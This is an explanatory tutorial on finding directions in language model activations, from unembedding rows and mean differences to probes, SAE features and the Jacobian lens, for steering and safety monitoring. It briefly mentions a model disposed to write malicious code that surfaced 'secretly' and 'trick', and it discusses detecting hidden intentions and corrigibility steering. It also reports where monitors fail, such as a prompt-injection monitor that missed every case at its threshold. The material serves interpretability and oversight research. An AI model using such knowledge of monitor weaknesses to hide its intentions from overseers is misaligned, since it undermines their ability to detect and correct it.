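# Token-anchored and data-derived directions for steering and monitoring language models

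## What a direction is and how it is used

A large language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, transforms them in stages, and then predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. For instance, there are directions for refusing a request and for positive sentiment. Without retraining the model, researchers can use a concept's direction to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model runs (monitoring) or to push the model toward or away from the concept (steering).

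Researchers find these directions in two ways. They can pick a word from the model's vocabulary and work out which direction makes the model more likely to produce it. They can also collect two sets of texts, such as polite and rude replies, and look at how the numbers the model computes differ between them. The two methods can give directions that have very little in common, even for what looks like the same concept.

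### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which depends on little more than the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at that position. Both add their output to the residual stream, so at any layer the stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

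*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. What one layer writes to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Some components seem to do this by writing the negative of the earlier output. The stream's vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

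After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with a token's row is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. So each row is already a direction for a particular token. Moving the final vector along the row for "Paris" raises the score for "Paris".

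Nothing in the architecture encourages each number in the vector to stand for one concept. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. A concept can therefore lie along any direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that it lies along some straight direction. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that projecting the stream onto this direction measures the concept, and that adding the direction to the stream changes the model's behavior accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many successful detectors and steering experiments support the hypothesis, but there are also solid counterexamples, including concepts that models spread over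 several interacting subspaces.

### Reading and writing

Reading a direction means taking its dot product with the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions and the direction for some concept were d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. At one position the stream holds h = (2, 1, −1), and the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0. At another position it holds (1, −1, 3), and the dot product is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A monitor with its threshold at 1.5 flags only the first position. The stream's third coordinate doesn't affect the result because the third coordinate of d is 0.

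Writing changes the vector. Adding αd to h, where α is the steering strength, is meant to push the model toward the concept. With α = 5, the vector (2, 1, −1) becomes (5, 5, −1), and reading it again gives 7, the old 2 plus the added 5. Ablation is meant to take the concept out by subtracting h's component along d, which here gives h − 2d = (0.8, −0.6, −1), whose dot product with d is zero. Both edits leave the part of h at right angles to d unchanged, but this is guaranteed only at the point of the edit. The edit also changes the input to every later layer, and people have to find out by experiment what effect that has.

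*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) uses one direction both to detect a behavior and to change it. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, wraps its answer in markdown code fences every time someone asks it for JSON. The direction is the unembedding row for the opening brace minus the row for the code-fence marker. Projecting the model's activations onto this direction separates fenced answers from clean ones. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 with α = 3.5 stopped the fencing on every query, while the JSON stayed valid and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect on the fencing. This is close to the best case, because the queries were deliberately trivial sums and output format is about as shallow as a behavior gets.

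### Two families of directions

The two families differ in what defines the concept. For a token-anchored direction, one or more vocabulary items define it, and the researcher connects them to the residual stream through the model's output weights or gradients. Examples include unembedding rows and the vectors of the Jacobian lens, which carries those rows back to earlier layers. For a data-derived direction, a set of texts defines the concept, and the researcher runs them through the model to collect activations. Examples include mean differences, probes and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

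Galeone and colleagues built two directions, one data-derived and one token-anchored, for a model's internal signal that a question is about something that does not exist. They derived the first from activations on questions about invented and real entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and the same question about real countries. For the second, they averaged the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average row for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris".

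The distinction between token-anchored and data-derived directions is not sharp, because computing a token-anchored direction can also require text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages gradients over a thousand prompts. These prompts are unlabeled and don't determine which word each vector stands for. A different thousand prompts might make the vector for "lightning" slightly better or worse, but it would still be the vector for "lightning". These vectors also tend to have the effects their words suggest. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), adding a word's vector halfway up the model made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tried, in 18 of 19 models.

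SAE features are a less clear-cut kind of data-derived direction. An SAE learns its dictionary of directions from unlabeled text, and a person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so no one chooses the concept beforehand. The features still count as data-derived because the texts determine what they respond to. Galeone and colleagues' hand-picked words also depend partly on data, since they chose the confident openers by looking at how the model begins its fabricated answers.

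### Why the choice matters

The usefulness of a direction depends on four things. Specificity is whether it captures the intended concept rather than something correlated with it. Side effects are whatever else changes when someone steers with it. Generalization is whether it still works on prompts, tasks, languages or models other than those used to produce it. Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors often degrade even on closely related tasks. Monitoring value is whether reading the direction in a running model detects the relevant state early enough to act, without too many false alarms.

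Whether a direction is token-anchored or data-derived determines what a safety team needs before it can start. A data-derived direction requires examples, and good examples of the most worrying behavior, such as a model hiding its intentions, are hard to find. A token-anchored direction requires only a word, and a readout can rank the whole vocabulary at once, so it may reveal something nobody thought to look for. In a Claude model disposed to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens surfaced "secretly" and "trick". However, in its basic form the lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and many important concepts have none.

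A bad choice can also backfire. Galeone and colleagues' data-derived direction separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more, when a team might reasonably have expected the model to become more careful about invented entities.

### The measures

**Cosine** measures how closely two directions agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so in d dimensions each one averages 1/d for a random vector. If the axes are rotated so that the other direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is just the random vector's first coordinate, which has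 an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a typical size of about 0.051 for 384 dimensions, or 2.9 degrees away from a right angle. At 768 dimensions the typical size is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three times that. For Gemma 2-2B the typical size is about 0.02.

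That baseline assumes vectors spread evenly in all directions, which real vectors do not. Galeone and colleagues observe that a single unembedding row mostly points along what all tokens have in common, so two rows can have a sizable cosine even if the words are unrelated. Two vectors can also have a cosine above chance without being closely aligned. The two detectors of invented entities have a cosine of 0.11 with each other, which is several times the chance level, but the angle between them is about 83 degrees, and roughly 1% of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

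Small overlaps between the families can still matter. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared text-derived directions for switching a model from one tool to another with the difference between the unembedding rows of the two tools' names. In instruction-tuned models, the cosines were 0.12 to 0.24, against 0.013 for random directions. The part of each steering direction that lay along the vocabulary difference made up only 7–17% of its length. That part alone steered the models successfully when scaled to the size of the full direction.

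**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two harmful texts score 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

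An AUROC does not involve any threshold, and a working monitor has to have one. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags at its threshold; the true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful cases it flags. These can look much worse than the AUROC does. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for high-stakes inputs, built from activations together with visible text, that reached an AUROC of 0.957. At the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of the positives. Another monitor, for agents under prompt injection, had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 cases at its 5% setting. (Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so counts this test as too small to settle much.)

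False alarms also add up over repeated checks. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. Gao calculates that setting a threshold with a certified 5% false positive rate, at 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent harmless cases.

A single AUROC can also hide how performance depends on timing. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives a hospital example, the Epic Sepsis Model, which has an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC falls to 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The drop suggests that the model partly picks up the clinicians' suspicion.

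The effect of steering depends heavily on the **steering strength** α. Too small a value does nothing, and too large a value ruins the output because the added vector swamps everything else in the stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the values in between for a simplified model and tests the predictions on eleven real ones. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, so there is a range of strengths where steering favors the target concept and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. That range varies with the prompt and differs greatly between models. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 for Gemma, 5 for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

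Raw values of α are therefore a poor basis for comparing directions, since a direction can look stronger only because the model was pushed harder along it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead hold the side effect fixed. They measure it by recording the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences with and without steering, then computing the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** between them. For original probabilities p and steered probabilities q, this is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q), measured in nats. A divergence of zero means that steering did not change the predictions. If a model was split evenly between two tokens, steering it to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, and steering it to 90–10 gives 0.51.

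Sadeghi and Becker average this disruption over the neutral sentences, adjust the strength of each direction until the average reaches the same small value, and then compare how far each direction moved the target behavior. This makes the comparison much fairer, though directions that disrupt neutral text equally may not equally disrupt the task the model is doing.

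## Directions computed from texts

Every method in this family first converts each text into one vector by taking the residual stream at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several. The texts usually form two groups, positive ones that show the concept and negative ones that lack it. The methods differ in how they compute a single direction from these vectors.

### Subtracting activations

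The simplest method, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023 as activation addition, needs only two texts. It takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations while the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made an "all caps" vector this way from one prompt in capitals and one control prompt. When this vector was added to its activations, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting, though Lindsey acknowledges cherry-picking this example. A vector made from a single pair captures every difference between the two prompts, including unintended ones.

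Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs in 2024 and called the method contrastive activation addition (CAA). Each of their pairs was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter appended, one letter for the target behavior and one for its opposite. For N pairs with activations h⁺ and h⁻, the direction is

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

Averaging the differences between paired activations gives the mean difference between the two groups, so shuffling the partners would not change the result. Pairing still helps because anything a question contributes equally to both of its activations cancels exactly.

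Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that if the same vector is added to every negative activation, the mean difference brings those activations closest, in average squared distance, to their positive partners. This follows because a mean minimizes squared error. The proof doesn't cover how later layers use the shifted activations, or activations that were already positive. When Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), steering cut the average probability of the corrigible answer by 44 percentage points on questions where the model already favored it.

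A variant called the centered concept vector gives a direction for almost any word. Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words, such as "desks", "laughter" and "justice". This removes what all such requests have in common and leaves what is particular to the word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same method.

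Lindsey's vector for lightning is a mean difference between one text and a baseline of 100 words. Lindsey notes that the reversed vector has no obvious meaning, since "everything else, on average" is not the opposite of lightning. The result also depends on the baseline. Most of the 100 words are common nouns, so a vector for "Marie Curie" computed against them would contain features common to people's names, as well as anything specific to Curie.

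### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In pooled PCA, the researcher combines positive and negative activations and takes the first component, without using labels. This works if the concept is the largest source of variation in the texts, which is not guaranteed.

Zou and colleagues, whose 2023 paper named the field of representation engineering, instead took the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. PCA normally subtracts the average before it looks for variation. Im and Li consider the ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The differences are then identical, so after centering there is no variation and no first component. More generally, centered PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, while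 the researcher wants the direction they share. Reversing the subtraction for a random half of the pairs fixes this, because the shared vector then appears with both signs and becomes a source of variation.

Implementations also differ on the pairing. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called LAT that takes differences between randomly paired activations. If the pairing really is random, these differences have twice the covariance of the pooled activations. With enough pairs, the first component is then the same as in pooled PCA, and the benefit of matched questions is lost.

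The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because d and −d describe the same axis. Steering with an uncorrected "honesty" component is as likely to make a model less honest as more. The usual correction is to project both groups onto the component and flip it if the positive group has the lower average. If the component is unrelated to the concept, the resulting sign depends only on noise.

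Adding the mean difference gave the highest multiple-choice accuracy on all seven behaviors Im and Li tested. For corrigibility it reached 90%, against 68% for PCA on differences and 62% for pooled PCA. The gap may overstate how much better the direction is. The principal components had length 1, the mean difference kept its natural length, and the search stopped at three times each vector, so the PCA steering may have been weaker. But Im and Li also plotted the corrigibility activations, and the two groups differed almost at right angles to the PCA direction, which stronger steering would not have fixed.

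PCA is more useful when nobody knows what contrast to look for. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and ran PCA on them. In all three models they tried, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like the default assistant. They then switched to a mean difference between the default assistant and the roles, which had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at each model's middle layer. They recommend the mean difference because the first component in another model might capture a different contrast.

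### Logistic probes

A logistic probe estimates the probability that a text is positive as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until these probabilities fit the labels. The direction is w. Probes are mainly a tool for detection, but Li and colleagues used them for steering in 2023, under the name inference-time intervention.

A probe that starts with w and b at zero gives every text a probability of one half. If the groups are the same size, the first training step then moves w exactly along the mean difference. After that, the texts that the probe still gets wrong or is unsure about dominate the updates, and w shifts toward directions that separate the groups reliably, even if the gap between the groups along them is small. The Fisher discriminant does something similar in one step, by correcting the mean difference for the spread within groups.

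This flexibility makes a probe easy to overfit when there are few texts. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of up to d + 1 points, barring special arrangements of the points. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts, a probe could reach perfect training accuracy on random labels. A probe therefore needs a penalty on large weights, and its accuracy is informative only when measured on held-out texts.

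The length of w is also a poor guide to how far to steer, so Li and colleagues rescale w to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. Im and Li found that the rescaled vector pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter, and that it did worse on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the probe vector had the larger effect for three of the seven behaviors. For corrigibility, adding and subtracting this vector gave scores 7.6 points apart on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 points for the mean difference.

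### Sparse autoencoder features

Getting a direction from a sparse autoencoder takes two separate steps, learning the dictionary and choosing from it. The SAE encodes an activation h as a much longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from the list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ|zⱼ|, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. Each feature has its own vector in W_dec, and researchers add this decoder direction to the residual stream to steer the model. They normally read a feature's activation through the encoder, whose weights for that feature can point in a somewhat different direction.

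Training the dictionary takes the most compute. For *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) trained one with 65,536 features on 77 million activations from a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. That SAE keeps the 256 largest feature activations and zeroes the rest, instead of using a sparsity penalty like the one above. Many teams skip this training. The steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), for example, fetches ready-made features from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue.

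A label based on the inputs that activate a feature may not describe the effect of adding that feature. The easiest way to choose a feature, searching the catalogue for a label such as "happiness", may therefore find one that doesn't steer toward happiness. Morise cites two studies in which more interpretable features did not necessarily steer better.

Another way is to run two contrasting sets of texts through the SAE and score each feature on how differently it behaves between them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four scores: the gap in mean activation, the gap in how often the feature is active, a combination of those two, and the mutual information between the feature and the model's behavior. The steering vector is then a weighted sum of the top-scoring features, often hundreds of them. This vector is close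 to the mean difference, but the SAE makes it possible to leave features out. If every feature were included and weighted by its gap in mean activation, the sum would be exactly the mean difference of the activations reconstructed by the SAE.

The scores are only a rough guide to which features steer well. Liu and colleagues kept the 50 highest-scoring features and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original top 100. The researchers attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides one concept among several similar features and only some of them score well. With the mean-activation score, adding back features whose decoder directions were similar to those of the top features raised success at detoxifying Llama 2 7B's text from 80.8% to 85.3%, though most gains in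 their tests were smaller.

Researchers can also choose features by their effect on the output, adding one feature at a time and measuring how the next-token probabilities change. This tests for the effect that steering relies on. A feature chosen because it raises the probability of certain words is partly anchored to those words, even though its direction came from data, so it has traits of both families. A poor result for "SAE steering" on a benchmark such as AxBench can reflect the dictionary, the choice of feature, or both.

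### Layer, position, length and number of examples

Two teams can use the same formula on the same texts and still get different directions, because they have several other decisions to make.

The layer chosen for steering is usually near the middle of the model. In Im and Li's experiments on a Llama model, steering improved up to about layer 13 and then got worse, and steering the residual stream at the end of a layer tended to work better than steering at three other points within the layer. Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Siu and colleagues search layers from 25% to 80% of the model's depth, try several strengths at each, and discard any setting that shifts predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence above 0.1. Such a search requires validation data beyond the texts used to compute the direction.

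The **token position** affects what the direction represents. The activation at the last token of the prompt reflects the request and what the model is about to do. It can't depend on the answer's length or wording, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. An average over the answer's tokens reflects how the answer reads. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes both, and an average over the prompt, and uses the answer average for its experiments.

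The mean difference has a natural length, because adding it at a strength of 1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one. A principal component has length 1 regardless of the size of the effect. Lu and colleagues scale their steering vectors to the typical length of the residual stream at the layer to make strengths comparable. In detection by dot product, the length of a direction affects only the threshold.

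The **number of examples** in earlier work ranged from 12 prompts to more than 1,000, according to Siu and colleagues. For a rough idea of how this can affect accuracy, suppose the true averages of the two groups are a distance 1 apart, and a typical text lies 5 away from its group's average. With n unpaired texts per group, random error adds a vector of length about 5√(2/n) to the estimate, mostly at right angles to the true direction. For n = 12, the error is about twice the true difference, and the estimate has a cosine of roughly 0.44 with the true direction. For n = 1,000, the cosine is about 0.98. Well-matched pairs need fewer texts because much of the scatter cancels.

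### Persona vectors

Writing hundreds of good contrasting texts by hand is slow. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the work for character traits such as sycophancy, and called the results persona vectors. All the researcher supplies is a trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reran the pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, using a larger set of questions from Lu and colleagues, in these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the name of a trait, such as "playful". It writes a one-sentence description, a scoring rubric, and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt in each pair demands the trait and the other demands its opposite.
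2. The model under study answers 240 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 2,400 answers. Lu and colleagues chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
3. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 100 on the rubric. Refusals drop out, as do answers below 50 under a prompt for the trait and answers above 50 under a prompt against it.
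4. The surviving conversations go back through the model, and the pipeline averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, at every layer.
5. At each layer, the average for the negative answers is subtracted from the average for the positive ones. For its own experiments, *Anatomy of Post-Training* used the vector at layer 24 of 32, scaled to length 1.

The formula is still the mean difference, and only the source of the texts is new. Smaller runs are common. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used 400 answers per trait, and *Persona Matters* used 20 questions with five variants of each instruction. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter only a little. In *PERSONA* (2026), using larger models to write them slightly improved how well the vectors steered Llama 3 8B.

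The scoring step removes answers that failed to show the trait, but it doesn't remove other differences between the groups. For example, playful answers might also be shorter or have more exclamation marks. The system prompt is still in the context when the pipeline records activations, so the vector may partly encode being told to act a certain way. If fewer than five answers on either side pass the filter, the pipeline uses the unfiltered set instead. This happened only for "evil", the most worrying trait for safety work, so its vector came from less reliable texts than the others did.

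### A confounded contrast set

Suppose a team wants an honesty direction and writes an honest and a dishonest answer to each of four questions. The honest answers contain caveats, so they run longer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the residual stream has just three coordinates, for honesty, length and topic, and the eight answers give these activations:

| Question | Honest answer | Dishonest answer |
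|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 6) | (−1, −1, 6) |
| 2 | (1, 1, −6) | (−1, −1, −6) |
| 3 | (1, 3, 6) | (−1, −3, 6) |
| 4 | (1, 3, −6) | (−1, −3, −6) |

A perfect method would return (1, 0, 0). None of them does:

| Method | Direction, scaled to length 1 | Cosine with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair, question 1 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 |
| Single pair, question 3 | (0.32, 0.95, 0) | 0.32 |
| Mean difference | (0.45, 0.89, 0) | 0.45 |
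| Pooled PCA | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| PCA on paired differences, centered | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| PCA on paired differences, order randomized | (0.38, 0.92, 0) | 0.38 |
| Logistic probe, no weight penalty, trained to convergence | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 |
| SAE feature with the largest gap in mean activation | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The mean difference weights each coordinate by the size of its gap, so length gets twice the weight of honesty. Pooled PCA picks up the topic, which varies most. Centered PCA on the differences discards honesty because its gap is the same in every pair, and keeps length because its gap varies. The probe starts in the direction of the mean difference but ends with equal weights on honesty and length, because the answers that are hardest to tell apart, those to questions 1 and 2, differ equally in both. The SAE row is based on an ideal dictionary with one feature for honesty and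 another for length. The score selects the length feature, but here a person could at least notice the error by reading the label.

Every direction in the table except pooled PCA separates the eight answers perfectly (AUROC 1), and would do the same on held-out answers written in the same style. The directions fail only when longer answers are no longer the honest ones. For example, a short honest answer at (1, −3, 0) scores −2.2 on the mean difference and −1.4 on the probe, so both would flag it as dishonest. Steering with the mean difference would mostly make the model wordier.

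The best fix is to match the lengths within each pair. Every difference is then (2, 0, 0), and the mean difference points exactly along the honesty direction. The team could instead add four questions where the dishonest answer is longer by the same amounts. This corrects the mean difference and the probe, because length no longer predicts the label. PCA would still fail because it finds variation regardless of labels, and both versions of PCA on paired differences would now return only the length direction.

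Length is also a practical problem. *Anatomy of Post-Training* compares SAE features between the preferred and rejected answers in a training set. If the preferred answers are longer, almost any feature has more chances to become active in them. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the activation gap found in the rest of the data.

Some confounds are harder to remove because they are part of how the model behaves. *Anatomy of Post-Training* computes its "refusal" direction as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on benign ones, at the last token of the prompt. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most benign ones, so the direction could represent refusing, recognizing harm, or a mixture of the two. Telling these apart requires harmful prompts that the model answers and benign prompts that it refuses.

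## Directions computed from the vocabulary

Token-anchored directions avoid confounds of this kind because they don't require contrasting examples. The hard part is connecting a word to the middle layers, since the model's output weights apply only to the final layer.

### Unembedding rows and contrasts

The simplest token-anchored direction is a single row of the unembedding matrix. If u is the row for "yes", adding a small vector of a given length to the final vector raises the score for "yes" most when the added vector points along u.

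But u can be a poor direction for "yes", because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, and whatever all the rows have in common has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose the rows for "yes", "no" and "table" are (5, 1, 0), (5, −1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). Adding the "yes" row to the final vector raises their scores by 26, 24 and 25. Most of that row's length is in the shared first coordinate, so "yes" gains only 2 points on "no". The "yes" row minus the "no" row is (0, 2, 0). Scaled to the same length as the "yes" row, about 5.1, this difference raises "yes" by 5.1, lowers "no" by 5.1 and doesn't change "table", so "yes" gains 10.2 points on "no".

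The wasted part of the push can also reduce the differences between scores. Most models divide the final vector by its overall size before the unembedding, so a large push along the shared coordinate shrinks everything else in the vector. A single row also works poorly for reading a vector, because the dot product mostly measures the shared part.

The usual remedy is to average the rows for one set of tokens, A, and subtract the average for another set, B:

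d = (1/|A|) Σ u_a − (1/|B|) Σ u_b.

Galeone and colleagues' direction for cautious openings has this form. Averaging helps because a word often has several rows (with a leading space, without one, capitalized), and each row has its own quirks. The choice of B matters as much as the choice of negative texts does for a mean difference. Subtracting the average of the whole vocabulary would produce a direction that partly encodes how common the words in A are, because most tokens are rare and the rows for rare and common tokens tend to lie in different regions. A better B contains words that the model might plausibly use instead of those in A.

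### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying the output weights to the middle layers as if they were the last one. This is the logit lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalization. It gives the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, includes an example from a 34-layer Gemma model and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers the top tokens are filler such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" show up only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

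The model presumably identified the animal as a spider earlier than that, but a middle layer need not store "spider" along the unembedding row for "spider". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with the output weights. For example, a model might store "spider" along its first axis at layer 10, and a later layer might read the first axis and write to the second, where the unembedding row lies. The logit lens would then give "spider" a score of zero at layer 10, even though the concept is present and the later layer will use it.

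Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried to fix this by training a translator for each layer. The tuned lens replaces h with Ah + b before the unembedding, and training adjusts the matrix A and offset b to make the readout match the model's final prediction. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

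That training objective also makes the tuned lens weak at finding intermediate steps. If an early activation contains clues about what kind of word will come out, the lens can best match the output by predicting the most likely word of that kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt whose answer is the color of Mars. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward, while "Mars" appears only at lower ranks in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's matrix A is close to the identity, so it decodes the activation almost exactly as the logit lens does. Its better predictions there come from b, which is the same for every input.

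### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, also applies a matrix before the unembedding, but computes that matrix from the model's gradients rather than training it to predict anything.

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a tiny vector δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector z at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. It can't affect earlier positions, because attention only looks back. For a small enough δ the shift is very nearly linear:

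change in z at t′ ≈ (∂z_t′/∂h_t) δ.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes as coordinate j of h changes.

The case t′ = t shows how this relates to the logit lens. Each layer adds something to the stream, so its own Jacobian is I + F, where I is the identity and F describes what the layer adds in response to a change. With two layers left, the total is

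(I + F₂)(I + F₁) = I + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁.

The logit lens keeps only the identity term, I, while the Jacobian lens keeps all the terms, including F₂F₁, which accounts for one layer acting on another's output.

However, the F terms depend on the prompt. In a question about web-spinning animals, a small push toward "spider" might raise "eight", but in a horror story it might raise "scream". Gurnee and colleagues want the effect that the push tends to have anywhere, so they average the Jacobian over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens drawn from text like the model's pretraining data:

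J_ℓ = E[∂z_t′/∂h_t].

Averaging largely cancels effects that point in different directions in different contexts and keeps the consistent ones. Because the average includes later positions, a direction can score highly for a word that the model is likely to use later, even if the word would make no sense as the next token.

The last step is to send the activation through this average map and then through the usual output operations:

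lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

On the spider prompt in the *J-Space* tutorial, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks a token for the animal first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows it. The Jacobian lens predicts the next token less well than the other two lenses do. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a good sign, since the lens isn't designed to predict the output.

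The result for a token is only approximately the average gradient of that token's score. As *REVEAL* (2026) points out, the final normalization comes between the residual stream and the scores, and its derivative changes with the context. Averaging the Jacobians and then applying the output operations therefore gives a somewhat different answer from averaging the gradients of the scores.

Researchers have tried several variants of the lens. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because the last layer sometimes adds noise. Holding attention patterns fixed during the gradient computation slightly changes the strength of the resulting directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that such choices made little difference. The J++-lens from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* changes the method more. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the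 Jacobian separately for each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of the eight matrices.

Averaging over all pairs of positions may also be wasteful. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbor. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or take in information from many earlier ones. A lens built from only the top 10–20% of pairs revealed intermediate concepts at more layers and positions than the ordinary lens.

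### What fitting costs

Computing the full Jacobian for a prompt takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. Each pass starts from one coordinate of the final vector, at every position at once, and gives the corresponding row of the Jacobian for all layers. The pass gives a sum over later positions, whereas the formula uses an average. For sequences of equal length, the two differ only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes from the readout. For a model with 5,120 dimensions, 1,000 short prompts require about five million backward passes, though in practice many run together in a batch.

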